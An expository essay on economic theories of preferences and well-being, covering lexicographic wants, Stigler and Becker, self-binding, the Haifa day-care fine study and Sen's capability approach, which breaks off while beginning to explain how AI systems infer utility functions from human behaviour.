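A less extreme traveller might care only about water until she has three litres, and only about comfort after that. Her utility could be *w* below three litres and 3 + *c* from three litres upwards, even if water varies continuously. This is closer to Georgescu-Roegen's picture, in which people satisfy one want and then move on to the next. So a hierarchy of wants doesn't always rule out a utility function, but it does rule out a rate of exchange, since no tent would persuade either traveller to give up water she still needs.

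The best reply to Georgescu-Roegen involves risk. The ecological economist Mayumi reports Kenneth Arrow's observation that people may put an infinite value on their own lives and still accept a slightly higher risk of death for a price. Similarly, someone who would never swap her last water for a tent might accept a one-in-a-million chance of losing the water in return for one. If so, her choices fit the continuity axiom, and economists can use gambles to measure both wants on one scale. Mayumi mentions that people may instead treat such small risks as zero. Georgescu-Roegen rejected the axiom altogether, though Stahn (2006), in *Ordre lexicographique, besoins et préférences dans l'œuvre de Georgescu-Roegen*, thinks he never finished the argument.

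Some people say they refuse to make trade-offs. Mayumi cites a 1991 study of wildlife in New England in which 67% of respondents agreed that people should preserve as much wildlife as possible "no matter what the cost". But they didn't have to pay anything to agree, and some might have changed their minds if they had been told how much preservation would cost.

Economists who accept that some wants come first can replace the single number with a ranked list of numbers. Rusonik, Samuelson and Gilboa (2026), in *Lexitarian Population Ethics*, describe a social planner who has several utility functions in order of priority. The planner adds up everyone's score on the first function and looks at the second only to break ties. If the first covers health and nutrition, the planner may accept somewhat worse nutrition for some people in order to give medicine to others, but won't cut anyone's nutrition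 to pay for art classes. This approach keeps much of the usual mathematics. The choice of which wants go into the first function also becomes very important, because the smallest total gain there outweighs any gain in the later ones.

### The same tastes at different prices

Stigler and Becker (1977), two economists at the University of Chicago, answered Veblen in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* by proposing that tastes neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. In their view, an economist who sees people behave differently should keep looking for a difference in prices or incomes.

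Stigler and Becker explain changes in behaviour without changes in taste by treating households as producers. Nora, for example, ultimately wants what they call music appreciation rather than concert tickets, and she produces it from her time and her skill as a listener. If an hour of her time is worth $12 and gives her one unit of appreciation, a unit costs her $12. After a few years of practice, an hour gives her two units, so a unit costs $6. She listens to more music because appreciation now costs her less, though her tastes haven't changed.

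Whether she also spends more *time* on it depends on how strongly she responds to the price. If she goes from 4 units a week to 12, her listening time rises from four hours to six. If she goes from 4 to only 6, it falls to three hours.

Heroin works the other way round, because past use weakens the effect of each dose. Suppose that after some months a dose gives a user half as much euphoria as before, so that euphoria costs twice as much. If he responds by cutting his euphoria by a quarter, he needs one and a half times as much heroin. Stigler and Becker conclude that people become addicted to heroin because their demand for euphoria is insensitive to price, whereas the usual view is that addiction causes the insensitivity. They also predict that taxes on harmful drugs and prison sentences for dealers will do little to reduce addicts' use and will mainly make addicts poorer.

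Stigler and Becker explain habits, which were central to Veblen's account, as a way to make fewer decisions. Suppose Nora buys coffee every week. She spends $5 worth of time comparing shops and finds a price of $10, which then rises by 1% with each purchase. Their formula for the best number of purchases between searches is roughly √(2*C*/(δ*p*)), where *C* is the cost of a search, δ the rate at which the price rises and *p* the price she finds. For Nora, this is √(10/0.1) = 10. If she searches every ten weeks, she pays about $10.95 a week, including the cost of searching, compared with $15 if she searches every week.

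So Nora can have habits and acquire a love of music without any change in her utility function. She also isn't passive, since she invests in her future enjoyment. But nobody can observe a unit of music appreciation, and an economist who infers Nora's skill from how much she listens can't then use that skill to explain her listening.

The theory does have some independent implications. Stigler and Becker say that older people adapt less to a changed society because they have fewer years in which to benefit from new skills. Older people's tastes could also simply be more settled. But if Stigler and Becker are right, a 30-year-old who is abroad for only a year should also adapt less than one who has emigrated for good, even if their tastes are equally settled.

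It is harder to believe that different people have similar tastes. In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, students who faced the same prices divided money very differently. To explain this by prices, an economist would have to find something in the students' pasts that made generosity cheaper for some of them. Stigler and Becker admit that their thesis can't be proved directly, and ask economists to judge it by how much it helps them explain. By that standard, the thesis can be a good rule for research even if it isn't true, because it discourages economists from inventing a new taste for every puzzle.

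Stigler and Becker treat advertising in the same way. They argue that an advertisement changes what people believe they will get for their money, whereas John Kenneth Galbraith had argued that advertisers create new wants. If Nora thinks a $30 scarf will bring her two units of prestige, she pays $15 a unit. If an advertisement persuades her that it will bring three, the price per unit falls to $10. Stigler and Becker allow that her belief may be false. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, makes a complaint like Galbraith's about AI systems, which could become very good at satisfying wants that they helped to create.

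### Changing one's mind about what to want

The economist Albert Hirschman replied to Stigler and Becker in *Against Parsimony* (1985). He was willing to leave them the changes of taste that nobody argues about, such as a switch from apples to pears. But people also change what they want because they have decided, on reflection, that they ought to want something else. Hirschman called these changes of value and described them using Sen's idea of a meta-ranking. Bianchi (2016) sums up his view by reversing the Latin proverb to read *de valoribus est disputandum* (one should argue about values).

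Suppose Nora gives up meat. The usual theory can explain this if beef has become expensive or she has grown bored with it. But suppose the price of beef hasn't changed, and she reads about slaughterhouses, argues with her brother for a month, and concludes that she shouldn't want to eat animals. Stigler and Becker could answer that she has learned something about what she was buying, as she might from an advertisement. That is plausible if her reading taught her new facts, but less so if she already knew them and her brother's arguments made her see them differently.

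The economist McPherson points to political involvement as evidence for Hirschman. If people simply weighed the pros and cons of taking part, one would expect their involvement to change gradually, yet it can shift abruptly, as it did in the 1960s. But fixed preferences can produce sudden shifts too, which weakens this evidence. For example, 100 people might differ in how many others must protest before they join: the first needs none, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on. All 100 end up protesting. If the second person had needed two others instead of one, only the first would have protested, so a small difference in one person's preferences can greatly change the size of a protest. However, *“Good and Bad” (not “Good or Bad”)* (2016) also supports Hirschman, with experimental evidence that people's preferences change when they reflect.

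Hirschman also claimed that some activities are their own reward. An economist would normally treat the three hours Nora spends on a march to save the library as time she gives up for a tiny chance of changing the result. Hirschman thought that for people who strive for justice, truth or friendship, the striving is part of the benefit. If Nora marches because she values marching with her neighbours, she may be disappointed to learn that an online form would have done just as well, whereas when she votes out of duty, she would be delighted if the council called off the election.

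Economists can answer this claim by adding the march itself to Nora's utility function. They then have to give up the assumption that people always do less of something when it takes more effort, since she may want some of the effort.

### Binding a later self

Thomas Schelling noticed that people often try to stop themselves from giving in to later temptations. They put the alarm clock across the room so that they have to get up to switch it off. At a clinic in Denver that he described in 1984, cocaine addicts could write a letter confessing their addiction and leave it with the staff, who would post it if a random test found cocaine. A doctor might address his letter to the board that could take away his licence.

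A person with one stable ranking has no reason to remove an option or attach a penalty to it, because she can ignore any option she doesn't want. Schelling suggested thinking of people who do this as two selves who take turns being in charge, with the evening self trying to control the morning one. Their behaviour is especially hard for Stigler and Becker to explain, because they say that applying stable preferences consistently rules out valuing the present above the future.

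The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer found a way to describe this behaviour with one utility function. In *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001), they let people have preferences over menus as well as over what they eat. The value of a menu *A* is

*U*(*A*) = max [*u*(*x*) + *v*(*x*)] − max *v*(*y*),

where *x* and *y* range over the options on *A*, *u* measures how good an option is apart from temptation, and *v* measures how tempting it is. The person chooses the option with the highest *u* + *v*, and subtracts the strongest temptation on the menu.

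Suppose salad has *u* = 5 and *v* = 0 for Nora, while cake has *u* = 2 and *v* = 2. A restaurant that serves only salad is worth 5 to her. At one that serves both, she still orders salad, because its *u* + *v* is 5 and the cake's is 4, but the restaurant is worth only 5 − 2 = 3, since she has to resist the cake. If the cake's temptation, *v*, were 4, she would order it, and the restaurant would be worth 6 − 4 = 2. In both cases, she prefers the restaurant that serves only salad.

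This is a good reply to the claim that no utility function can describe people who bind themselves, but it doesn't settle what to do when the two selves disagree. If Nora makes a friend promise not to give her cigarettes and then begs for one, the friend has to decide which request to respect. McPherson notes that Schelling's "warring selves" leave out the reflection that Hirschman emphasised. Some smokers quit more by coming to see smoking differently than by overpowering their craving.

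### A fine for late parents

Samuel Bowles argued in *Endogenous Preferences* (1998) that markets and other institutions help form people's preferences. He cited the sociologist Melvin Kohn, who found that people whose jobs let them make their own decisions tend to value independence more, including in their children. A sceptic could answer that independent people look for such jobs. People may also behave differently in different institutions because the incentives differ, while their tastes stay the same.

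Changing an incentive and then changing it back helps to separate these explanations. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini did this in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), a 20-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents were late. After four weeks, six of the centres began fining parents 10 shekels, a little under $3, for coming more than ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing.

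Late arrivals by parents at the six centres roughly doubled over the next few weeks. At the start of week 17 the centres dropped the fine, but lateness stayed at the new level for the remaining four weeks. There was no comparable change at the four centres that never had a fine.

One explanation is that parents had been punctual because they felt bad about keeping the teachers waiting, and came to see lateness as a service they could buy. Stigler and Becker could describe this as a fall in price. If guilt had been as unpleasant as losing 25 shekels, and paying the 10-shekel fine removed the guilt, the cost of lateness fell from 25 shekels to 10. But then dropping the fine should have either restored the guilt and the old punctuality, or made lateness free and even more common. Neither happened, though 10 shekels may have been too little to matter by then, and four weeks may have been too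 short for the guilt to return.

Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation in which nobody's motives change. Parents may not have known what would happen if they were often late, and some may have feared that the centre would expel their child. When the owner set a small fine, they inferred that nothing worse would follow, and they still believed this after the fine was removed. One could test the two explanations by following parents who moved to another centre. Parents whose motives had changed should be late there too, while those who had only learned that one owner was lenient should be punctual again until they learned how lenient the new owner was.

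The study covered only ten centres in one city, and its authors don't claim that fines always backfire, since a large enough fine would presumably have worked. But it does show that economists can get even the direction of an effect wrong if they assume that a fine adds a cost and changes nothing else. Bowles emphasises that incentives can harm people's sense of obligation, but *“Good and Bad” (not “Good or Bad”)* finds experimental evidence that market society changes preferences for the better as well as for the worse.

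### Economics without minds

Gul and Pesendorfer also wrote the best-known modern defence of the standard model, *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). They say that economists model choices and make no claim about what goes on in people's heads. Friedman had asked economists to judge a theory by its predictions, and Gul and Pesendorfer add that the relevant predictions are about choices, so a brain scan can't refute an economic model. In their view, a utility function doesn't measure how happy people are, and economists shouldn't act as therapists who tell people what they should want.

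If economists keep to this, several objections no longer apply. Veblen's objection to treating people as calculators of pleasure fails, because nobody needs to be calculating anything. It doesn't matter whether Nora votes from duty or desire, or whether she gave up meat because of a taste or a value, as long as a model predicts what she does. Schelling's addicts show only that economists should include choices between menus, as Gul and Pesendorfer's model does.

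Objections based on choices remain. No ranking fits intransitive choices, whatever is going on in the person's mind. A traveller who wouldn't give up a drop of water for any tent would also show this in her choices. Gul and Pesendorfer accept that economists must change a model when choices contradict it.

The defence also has a drawback. If a utility function doesn't measure how well people's lives go, an economist can't use it to tell the day-care owner whether parents were better off with the fine. Gul and Pesendorfer accept this, and say that when economists call an outcome efficient, they are mainly helping to explain why some institutions last. Many economists want to say more than that when they advise governments.

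They also give up some evidence that would help predict behaviour. Before week 5, no parent in the six centres had made a choice involving a fine, so the owners couldn't have learned from past choices that lateness would double. After the fine failed, an owner who asked the parents why they came late might have heard "I thought I was paying for it" or "I realised you didn't mind". The first answer would suggest charging enough to cover a teacher's overtime, and the second would suggest sending a stern letter. Gul and Pesendorfer would let an economist use such answers to inspire a new model but not as evidence for it, so the owner would have to try one remedy and see what the parents did.

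## Does getting what you prefer make your life go well?

Suppose Nora lives in a small flat one year and a larger one the next. She prefers the larger flat in both years, so an economist who judged her life by her preferences would conclude that it had improved. But in the second year she is depressed and enjoys everything less. In the first year, her happiness is 8 in the small flat and would have been 10 in the larger one. In the second year, it would have been 3 in the small flat and is 5 in the larger one. Her happiness has therefore fallen from 8 to 5, even though she now has the flat she prefers.

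Gul and Pesendorfer could ignore the discrepancy because they don't use utility to judge how well people live. A government deciding whom to help needs some way to judge this. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) uses a case like Nora's to separate two ideas that economists often conflate. One is that happiness makes a life good. The other is that a person's preferences show how much other things, such as flats, are worth to them. He rejects both as complete accounts. He had already rejected inferring welfare from choices, because people sometimes act from commitment.

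### Dividing a hundred dollars

Welfarism is Sen's name for the view that we should judge states of affairs only by the utilities of the people in them. Utilitarianism, which adds the utilities up, is the best-known version. Sen argued against both in his 1979 Stanford lecture *Equality of What?*, using the example of a disabled person who gets half as much utility from any income as a "pleasure-wizard" does.

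Call them Ruth and Ben, and suppose we have $100 to divide between them. If an income of *y* dollars gives Ruth a utility of √*y* and Ben 2√*y*, three well-known rules divide the money like this:

| Rule | Ruth's income | Ben's income | Ruth's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make total utility as large as possible | $20 | $80 | 4.5 | 17.9 |
| Make their utilities equal | $80 | $20 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
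| Make their resources equal | $50 | $50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |

A utilitarian who starts from an equal split will move money from Ruth to Ben, because an extra dollar adds twice as much to his utility as to hers. The transfers stop only when Ben has four times as much money as Ruth. Ruth is then worse off than Ben both because she gets less out of any given income and because she has a smaller income.

The last row is roughly what the philosopher John Rawls would recommend. Rawls judges people's positions by "primary goods", which include rights, opportunities and income, and gives priority to those who have least. Ruth's disability doesn't count for him, because she has the same goods as Ben. Rawls worried that hard cases would distract us by arousing pity. Sen answers that such cases exist, and that ordinary differences in health, climate, work and body size also affect what people need.

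Equalising utility looks best for Ruth, but suppose she has a cheerful temperament that adds 7.1 to her utility whatever her income. She and Ben are then equally happy with $50 each, so this rule gives her nothing extra. The utilitarian still gives her $20, because her cheerfulness doesn't change how much another dollar would add to her utility. Yet her cheerfulness doesn't help her get around town. If we still think she has a claim to help, the claim can't rest on low utility, on an efficient use of money or on a lack of primary goods. Sen concludes that it must rest on what she is able to do.

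A utilitarian could object that Ruth might gain a great deal from her first few dollars if they bought her a wheelchair. Sen accepts that utilitarians would then favour her, but help may not be so cheap. A stricter welfarist could say that Ruth doesn't need help if she is content. Sen's example wouldn't persuade someone who really believes this, but he gives other reasons to doubt that contentment rules out a claim to help. Some claims aren't about well-being at all. A woman paid less than men doing the same job can complain without first showing that she is less happy than they are.

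### Learning to want less

Contentment is also a poor guide to how well someone's life is going when it comes from giving up hope. People have adaptive preferences when they have lowered their desires to match what they can expect to get. Sen writes that the downtrodden "come to lack the courage to desire things" that luckier people desire with confidence. If we judge their lives by how many of their desires they satisfy, they may seem to be doing well because they desire so little.

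The best-known evidence comes from a health survey of Singur, a rural area near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine (Lal and Seal 1949, *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*). Sen reports that 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in "indifferent" health, compared with 2.5% of widows. For "indifferent" health alone, the figures were 45.6% and zero. Widows were often among the worst-treated people in a Bengali village, so Sen took this gap to mean that they had learned not to see their ailments as worth remarking on.

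The widows are unlikely to have been so much healthier, but the figures don't show why they reported so little illness. Some may have known they were ill and thought it unwise to tell a stranger. The widowers may have been older. Surveys of this kind also often let one member of a household answer for another, as Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2017) point out in *Morbidity in India since 1944*, and a brother-in-law may not know or care how a widow feels.

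Sen later noticed a similar pattern among Indian states. Kerala has the best-educated and longest-lived people, and by far the highest rate of reported illness. Bihar, with poor schools and clinics, has the lowest reported rate. Americans report even more illness than Keralans, disease by disease. But Srinivasan and colleagues describe a 2009 study by Subramanian and others that compared individuals, in which Indians with no education were about 2.5 times as likely as those with post-secondary education to report having been sick in the past 15 days. Srinivasan and colleagues also analysed a 2014 survey themselves and found more reported illness among people of lower social and economic status.

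Sen could still be right that deprived people under-report illness. If 40% of poor people are ill and half of those who are ill say so, while 15% of rich people are ill and all of them say so, then the poor still report more illness than the rich (20% versus 15%). But these studies count against assuming that deprivation generally keeps people from reporting illness. The Singur widows may have been an extreme case.

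Deaths are better evidence than complaints, because they don't depend on what people expect from life. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987), Sen reports about 106 women per 100 men in Europe and North America, 102 in Africa and 93 in India. With Africa's ratio, India would have had about 30 million more women. Some researchers had reported that a typical Indian village woman, asked about her own welfare, would describe her family's. A survey of satisfaction might therefore have missed a disadvantage that was killing large numbers of women.

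Sen adds that modest wants can worsen inequality as well as hide it. When a family divides food and medical care, a wife who places little value on her own well-being tends to get less, and her small share then seems normal to her daughters.

People also adjust for reasons other than oppression. Someone who loses her hearing and takes up painting instead of music may be living very well. Sen counts her happiness as one of the things that make a life good, and objects only to treating it as the only one. To identify the others, he asks what a person would value on "serious and fearless reflection". The painter might endorse her new life on reflection, while a widow might realise that she wanted a doctor. The test is hard to apply, though, because we have to guess what someone would conclude under conditions she has never known.

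### One book and two readers

Sen thinks it would be a mistake to judge outcomes by preferences alone, even if fear didn't shape anyone's preferences. He had argued this in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), which criticised the Pareto principle. This principle holds that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the preferred outcome is better. Most economists find the principle much easier to accept than utilitarianism, because it doesn't require anyone to add up or compare people's utilities.

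Sen imagines two people, Prude and Lewd, with one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Either one of them reads it or no one does. Prude thinks it indecent, but would rather read it in disgust than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would get even more enjoyment from making Prude read it.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prude's ranking** | no one reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
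| **Lewd's ranking** | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | no one reads it |

Suppose we also think that people should decide for themselves what they read:

- If the choice is between Lewd reading the book and no one reading it, Lewd should decide. So it is better for Lewd to read it than for no one to.
- If the choice is between Prude reading it and no one reading it, Prude should decide. So it is better for no one to read it than for Prude to.
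- Both of them would rather Prude read it than Lewd. So, by the Pareto principle, it is better for Prude to read it than for Lewd to.

Whichever outcome we choose, another is therefore better. Lewd reading is better than no one reading, no one reading is better than Prude reading, and Prude reading is better than Lewd reading.

Sen proved that the problem is general. If people may have any preferences at all, no method of judging outcomes can respect unanimous preferences, give at least two people each the final say over one pair of outcomes, and always avoid such cycles. For example, suppose Ann ranks four outcomes *w*, *x*, *y*, *z*, from best to worst, and Bob ranks them *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*. Ann has the final say between *x* and *y*, and Bob between *z* and *w*. Then *x* beats *y* because Ann says so, *y* beats *z* because both prefer it, *z* beats *w* because Bob says so, and *w* beats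 *x* because both prefer it.

Suppose Prude and Lewd are choosing one of three restaurants for dinner together, and they rank the restaurants exactly as they ranked the three outcomes for the book. Neither has a special right to choose between any two restaurants, so no such right conflicts with their shared preference for one over another. If we knew only their rankings, we couldn't tell the two cases apart. We have to know what the preferences are about to see why Prude's wishes should count for less when the question is what Lewd reads.

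In *A Model for the Capability Approach*, Parikh (2025) writes that the conflict would not arise if each person had a private part of the world and nobody's utility depended on anyone else's part. Sen thought that society should leave people free to sleep on their backs or their bellies, whatever their neighbours prefer. But Parikh points out that a wife may care if her husband snores on his back, so it can be hard to say where a person's private part of the world ends.

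Some critics have replied that Prude and Lewd could sign a contract under which Prude reads the book and Lewd doesn't. Both would prefer this to what happens if each decides for themselves. Sen answered that somebody would then have to check that Prude was really reading, and that this would threaten liberty more than the original problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed treating rights as limits on what society may decide, instead of using them to rank outcomes. Under Nozick's proposal, Prude declines the book and Lewd reads it, and there is no cycle. But both would still prefer that Prude read it and Lewd didn't, so anyone who accepts this result has to accept that the Pareto principle doesn't always apply.

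### From a bicycle to a capability

At the end of *Equality of What?*, Sen suggested judging a position like Ruth's by "basic capabilities" instead of utility. These include being able to move about, eat enough and take part in the life of the community. He explains the idea with a bicycle in *Poor, Relatively Speaking* (1983). A bicycle is a commodity with the characteristic of providing transport. This lets its owner get around, which may give the owner pleasure. Economists usually look at what people own or how much they enjoy it, but Sen thinks they should look at what people can do with it.

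He calls the things a person does or is, such as cycling to work or being well nourished, functionings. A capability is the set of combinations of functionings that a person is able to achieve. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he writes these definitions in symbols:

- *x*ᵢ is the bundle of goods that person *i* has, and *c*(*x*ᵢ) gives the characteristics of those goods.
- *f*ᵢ is one way in which the person could use those characteristics, and *F*ᵢ is the set of all such ways.
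- *b*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(*c*(*x*ᵢ)) is the resulting combination of functionings.
- *h*ᵢ(*b*ᵢ) is how happy the person is with that life, and *v*ᵢ(*b*ᵢ) is how valuable it is.

If *X*ᵢ is the set of bundles that the person could obtain, the person's capability is

*Q*ᵢ(*X*ᵢ) = {*b*ᵢ : *b*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(*c*(*x*ᵢ)) for some *f*ᵢ in *F*ᵢ and some *x*ᵢ in *X*ᵢ}.

Suppose Nora and Ruth can each afford either a bicycle or a bus pass. A pair of numbers records whether a person gets around town and whether she gets exercise, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If Nora buys the bicycle, she can ride it (1, 1) or not (0, 0). If she buys the pass, she can use it (1, 0) or not (0, 0). Her capability is {(1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 0)}. Ruth uses a wheelchair and the buses have no ramps, so her capability is just {(0, 0)}, although *X* is the same for both women. If the town fits ramps, *F* changes and Ruth's capability grows to {(1,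 0), (0, 0)}, even though her income and the goods she can buy stay the same.

The economist Emmanuelle Bénicourt (2004), in *Against Amartya Sen*, complains that this is ordinary microeconomics in a new vocabulary. People still choose freely subject to a constraint, but they choose functionings instead of goods, and the constraint is their capability instead of their income. She is right about the form, but the comparison between people changes, because a standard model would give Nora and Ruth the same budget and would not count the ramps as increasing Ruth's.

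The distinction between goods and functionings also helps explain why the poverty line rises as countries get richer. Adam Smith observed that the clothes people need to appear in public without shame depend on local custom. The functioning is the same everywhere, but it costs more where others dress better. Sen used this point against a British minister, Rhodes Boyson, who thought it absurd to call people poor if they earned 50 times the average Indian income. Someone may need much more money in Britain than in India to entertain friends or follow what people are talking about.

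Capabilities matter even when people do the same thing. Suppose two people are equally undernourished, one because she has no money and the other because he is fasting for religious reasons. They have the same functioning, but only he could choose to eat. One way to account for this difference is to value the set *Q* as well as the life the person picks from it. Another is to describe the functioning more fully, so that going hungry when one could eat counts as a different functioning from going hungry. Sen had used the same method for the comfortable chair at the garden party.

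### Well-being and agency

A man who fasts to bring down a government and succeeds has achieved his goal, but he may have ruined his health. Sen calls this success agency achievement, which covers all of a person's goals, and distinguishes it from well-being. Someone who dies for a cause can also be very successful as an agent without being better off herself.

Sen also distinguishes well-being from the standard of living. If Nora's brother falls ill, her misery about it lowers her well-being but not her standard of living. Sen found this distinction in an edict that the Indian emperor Asoka had carved on a rock in the third century BC. Asoka observes in it that people who are well provided for are still injured when misfortune strikes their friends and relations.

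Suppose Nora leaves her job at a bank to run a food bank, runs it well and ends up exhausted and poor. Her preferences are a fair guide to how well she has achieved her goals, but a council deciding whether she needs help with her heating should ask how she is living.

### Who weighs the capabilities?

A list of functionings doesn't settle which of two lives is better when each is ahead in some respect. Bénicourt asks how a town that values both health and literacy should choose between hiring a doctor and hiring a teacher. She quotes John Stuart Mill, who thought that people with several ultimate principles would need a more general one for choosing between them. She says Sen provides no method for making the town's choice.

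Sen replies that we can often choose without exact weights. Suppose the doctor would add 6 points to the town's health and 1 to its literacy, while the teacher would add 2 and 4. If health has a weight of *w* and literacy 1 − *w*, the doctor is worth 6*w* + (1 − *w*) = 1 + 5*w*, and the teacher 2*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4 − 2*w*. The doctor is the better choice if *w* is above 3/7 (about 0.43). If the townspeople agree only that *w* is between 0.5 and 0.7, they should hire the doctor. If their views range from 0.3 to 0.6, the two options are unranked, and either is maximal in Sen's sense. Whatever the weights, they can rule out a second-rate teacher who would add only 1 and 3.

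This answers Mill's demand for an umpire in some cases, but someone still has to choose the ranges. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who developed the capability approach alongside Sen, proposes a list of ten central capabilities, including living a life of normal length, bodily health, safety from assault, forming one's own idea of a good life, being able to play, and taking part in politics. She thinks every government should guarantee its citizens a minimum level of each. As with the separate standards that Simon's job-seeker sets for salary and travel, a surplus of one capability can't make up for a shortage of another. A government therefore doesn't need exchange rates between capabilities as long as it can afford every minimum. If it can't, it has to choose between them, as the town has to choose between the doctor and the teacher.

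Sen has used lists of capabilities for particular purposes but refuses to draw up one list for every purpose. In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, he asks whether human rights require a full list. He thinks the people concerned should decide through public discussion which capabilities matter and how much, and that their answer may reasonably change with their circumstances. In *The Standard of Living*, he cites a study in which Joanna Mack and Stewart Lansley asked people in Britain what nobody should have to go without. The answers were fairly uniform, and by that standard about five million adults and two and a half million children, a seventh of the population, were poor.

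Sen and Nussbaum disagree partly about whom to trust. Nussbaum's list could impose a philosopher's idea of the good life on people who don't share it. But in a village where nobody listens to widows and the widows themselves expect little, public discussion could give their health very little weight. Sen would answer that such a discussion isn't open enough to count. That is plausible, but it means we need a standard for judging discussions before we can rely on their results.

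### China and India

Sen tried the approach on a comparison of China and India. According to the World Bank, income per head grew by 5.0% a year in China and 1.3% in India between 1960 and 1982, and China's was 19% above India's in 1982. These figures imply that China's income per head in 1960 was only 54% of India's, so India's was about 85% higher. (Sen wrote that India's was 54% higher, apparently a slip.) The World Bank's apparently precise figures therefore conflict with the economist Simon Kuznets's estimate that China's income per head was about 20% higher than India's in 1958.

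Measures of how people lived gave a clearer picture. Life expectancy was 67 in China and 55 in India. More than two-thirds of Chinese people could read, compared with about a third of Indians. But China had suffered a famine from 1959 to 1961, and its citizens had less access to news than India's. So China was ahead on some important functionings and behind on others. Sen didn't combine them into a single score, and asked why economists should reject "being vaguely right in favour of being precisely wrong".

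Bénicourt objects that anyone can compare life expectancy and literacy without mentioning capabilities, and that Sen's theory adds nothing to such studies. Sen indeed used no utilisation functions in these comparisons, and he measured what people achieved rather than what they were able to achieve. That difference hardly matters for early death, since few people choose it. But the theory does give a reason for treating life expectancy and literacy as the results that matter, when many economists would have treated them as side effects of income.

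### How much is a set of options worth?

To measure capability itself, we have to put a value on a set of lives when a person will lead only one of them. The simplest method is to value the set by its best member. Parikh does this in his formal model. If *v*(*i*, *w*) is how well off person *i* is in situation *w*, and each *f* in *C*ᵢ is something the person can do to change the situation, the person's capability is worth

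*V*(*i*, *w*) = max {*v*(*i*, *f*(*w*)) : *f* in *C*ᵢ}.

A public service is then worth the amount by which it raises *V*. Suppose Ruth's *V* is 2 if she stays at home and would be 7 if she could get to the cinema. A bus with a ramp that takes her there is worth 5 to her, and nothing to a neighbour who would drive anyway. A town could use such figures to compare a bus line with a swimming pool. Parikh suggests adding something to the income of New Yorkers because they have the subway.

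But this measure leaves out every option the person wouldn't take. If the man who is fasting prefers fasting to eating, *V* is the same whether or not he has any food. So it misses the difference between fasting and starving that capability was meant to capture.

One could instead measure freedom by counting options. Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proved in 1990 that this gives the only ranking consistent with three modest-looking assumptions. The first is that all sets with one option give the same freedom, because none of them offers a choice. The second is that having two options gives more freedom than having only one of them. The third is that adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which gives more freedom. A choice of three buses that differ only in colour would then give more freedom than a choice between a bus and a train.

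Sen rejects the first assumption. If *x* is better than *y*, he thinks that having only *x* gives a person more freedom than having only *y*, because she would have chosen *x*. Judging freedom therefore requires judging how good the options are, and preferences are one basis for doing so. Nobody has found a formula that most economists accept for combining the quality and variety of options. This is also a problem for anyone who wants an AI system to protect people's options.

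Parikh's model also shows how one person's capability can affect another's. Sona bought a car for $500 and offers it for $600 to Ravi, who values it at $900. If he buys it, he gains $300 and she gains $100. Then Ravi gets a gun and threatens to do her $1,000 worth of harm unless she gives him the car. She gives it to him, so he gains $900 and she loses $500. His capability has grown, but the payoffs total $400 in both cases, so a utilitarian who only added them up would see no change. A defender of the capability approach can object that Sona has lost the option of keeping her car safely, but must then decide whose capabilities count for more. Parikh suggests that we should usually help those in the worst position.

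### Is this paternalism?

Critics often complain that Sen's approach lets experts overrule people's own view of their lives. Sen puts the objection as "Who are you to reject the person's own utility?" He replies that a person's utility isn't the same as their evaluation of their life. Someone can say, without contradiction, that she still values having children but has learned to be happy without them. An official who judged her life only by her happiness would be ignoring her own evaluation of it. In Sen's view, the charge of paternalism applies only to someone who rejects her considered judgement. He can also point out that a capability is an opportunity, so a government can make sure everyone is able to eat without stopping anyone from fasting.

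Sen often describes capabilities as the ability to lead lives that people "have reason to value". The economist Robert Sugden challenges this by asking who will assess the reasons. If an official decides that Nora has no good reason to value gambling, closing the casino doesn't reduce her capability, however much she enjoys it. Sen would say that the reasons have to survive Nora's own scrutiny and open public debate. That prevents the official from deciding for her, but perhaps not a majority of her neighbours.

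In *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), Sugden proposed instead to judge an economy by whether people can get whatever they might want and are willing to pay for, even if their wants are unwise or inconsistent. Suppose Nora swears at noon that she won't eat a cake, but in the evening she would pay $3 for one that a baker would sell for $2. If something prevents the sale, Sugden counts a lost opportunity, without asking which of Nora's preferences is the true one. He proved that competitive markets provide all opportunities of this kind, even for people whose choices fit no utility function. Economists had usually defended markets by showing that they satisfy consistent preferences, and his result preserves part of that defence despite the experiments showing that preferences can be inconsistent.

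Sugden doesn't have to weigh capabilities because he takes what people start with as given. Nora and Ruth have the same money and are free to shop at the same bakery, so his criterion is satisfied even if Ruth can't get there. She could pay for a ramp if she had enough money, but to say that she should have more than Nora, we would need to compare what each woman can do. The criterion also counts a visit to the doctor among a widow's opportunities if she could pay the fee. Sen would want to know whether she could find out that she was ill, since he thinks people learn to recognise treatable illness partly from the schools and clinics around them.

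## What goes wrong when an AI system infers a utility function from what people do?

Economists infer people's preferences from their choices to predict behaviour or advise governments. Engineers do it so that an AI system can act on them. A system that copied what people do instead would also copy their mistakes, and it would have nothing to copy in situations that nobody has faced before.

Engineers mainly use two methods. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system observes someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. A reward function scores each action in each situation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, such as two answers to the same question. A program called a reward model learns to give higher scores to the outputs that people tend to prefer, and developers then train the AI system to produce outputs that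 score well.

### An exponential rule for mistakes

People sometimes pick something other than their favourite, so both methods need a rule for how often this happens. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the most common rule, which researchers call Boltzmann rationality after a formula in physics:

P(*c*) ∝ exp(β × *U*(*c*)).

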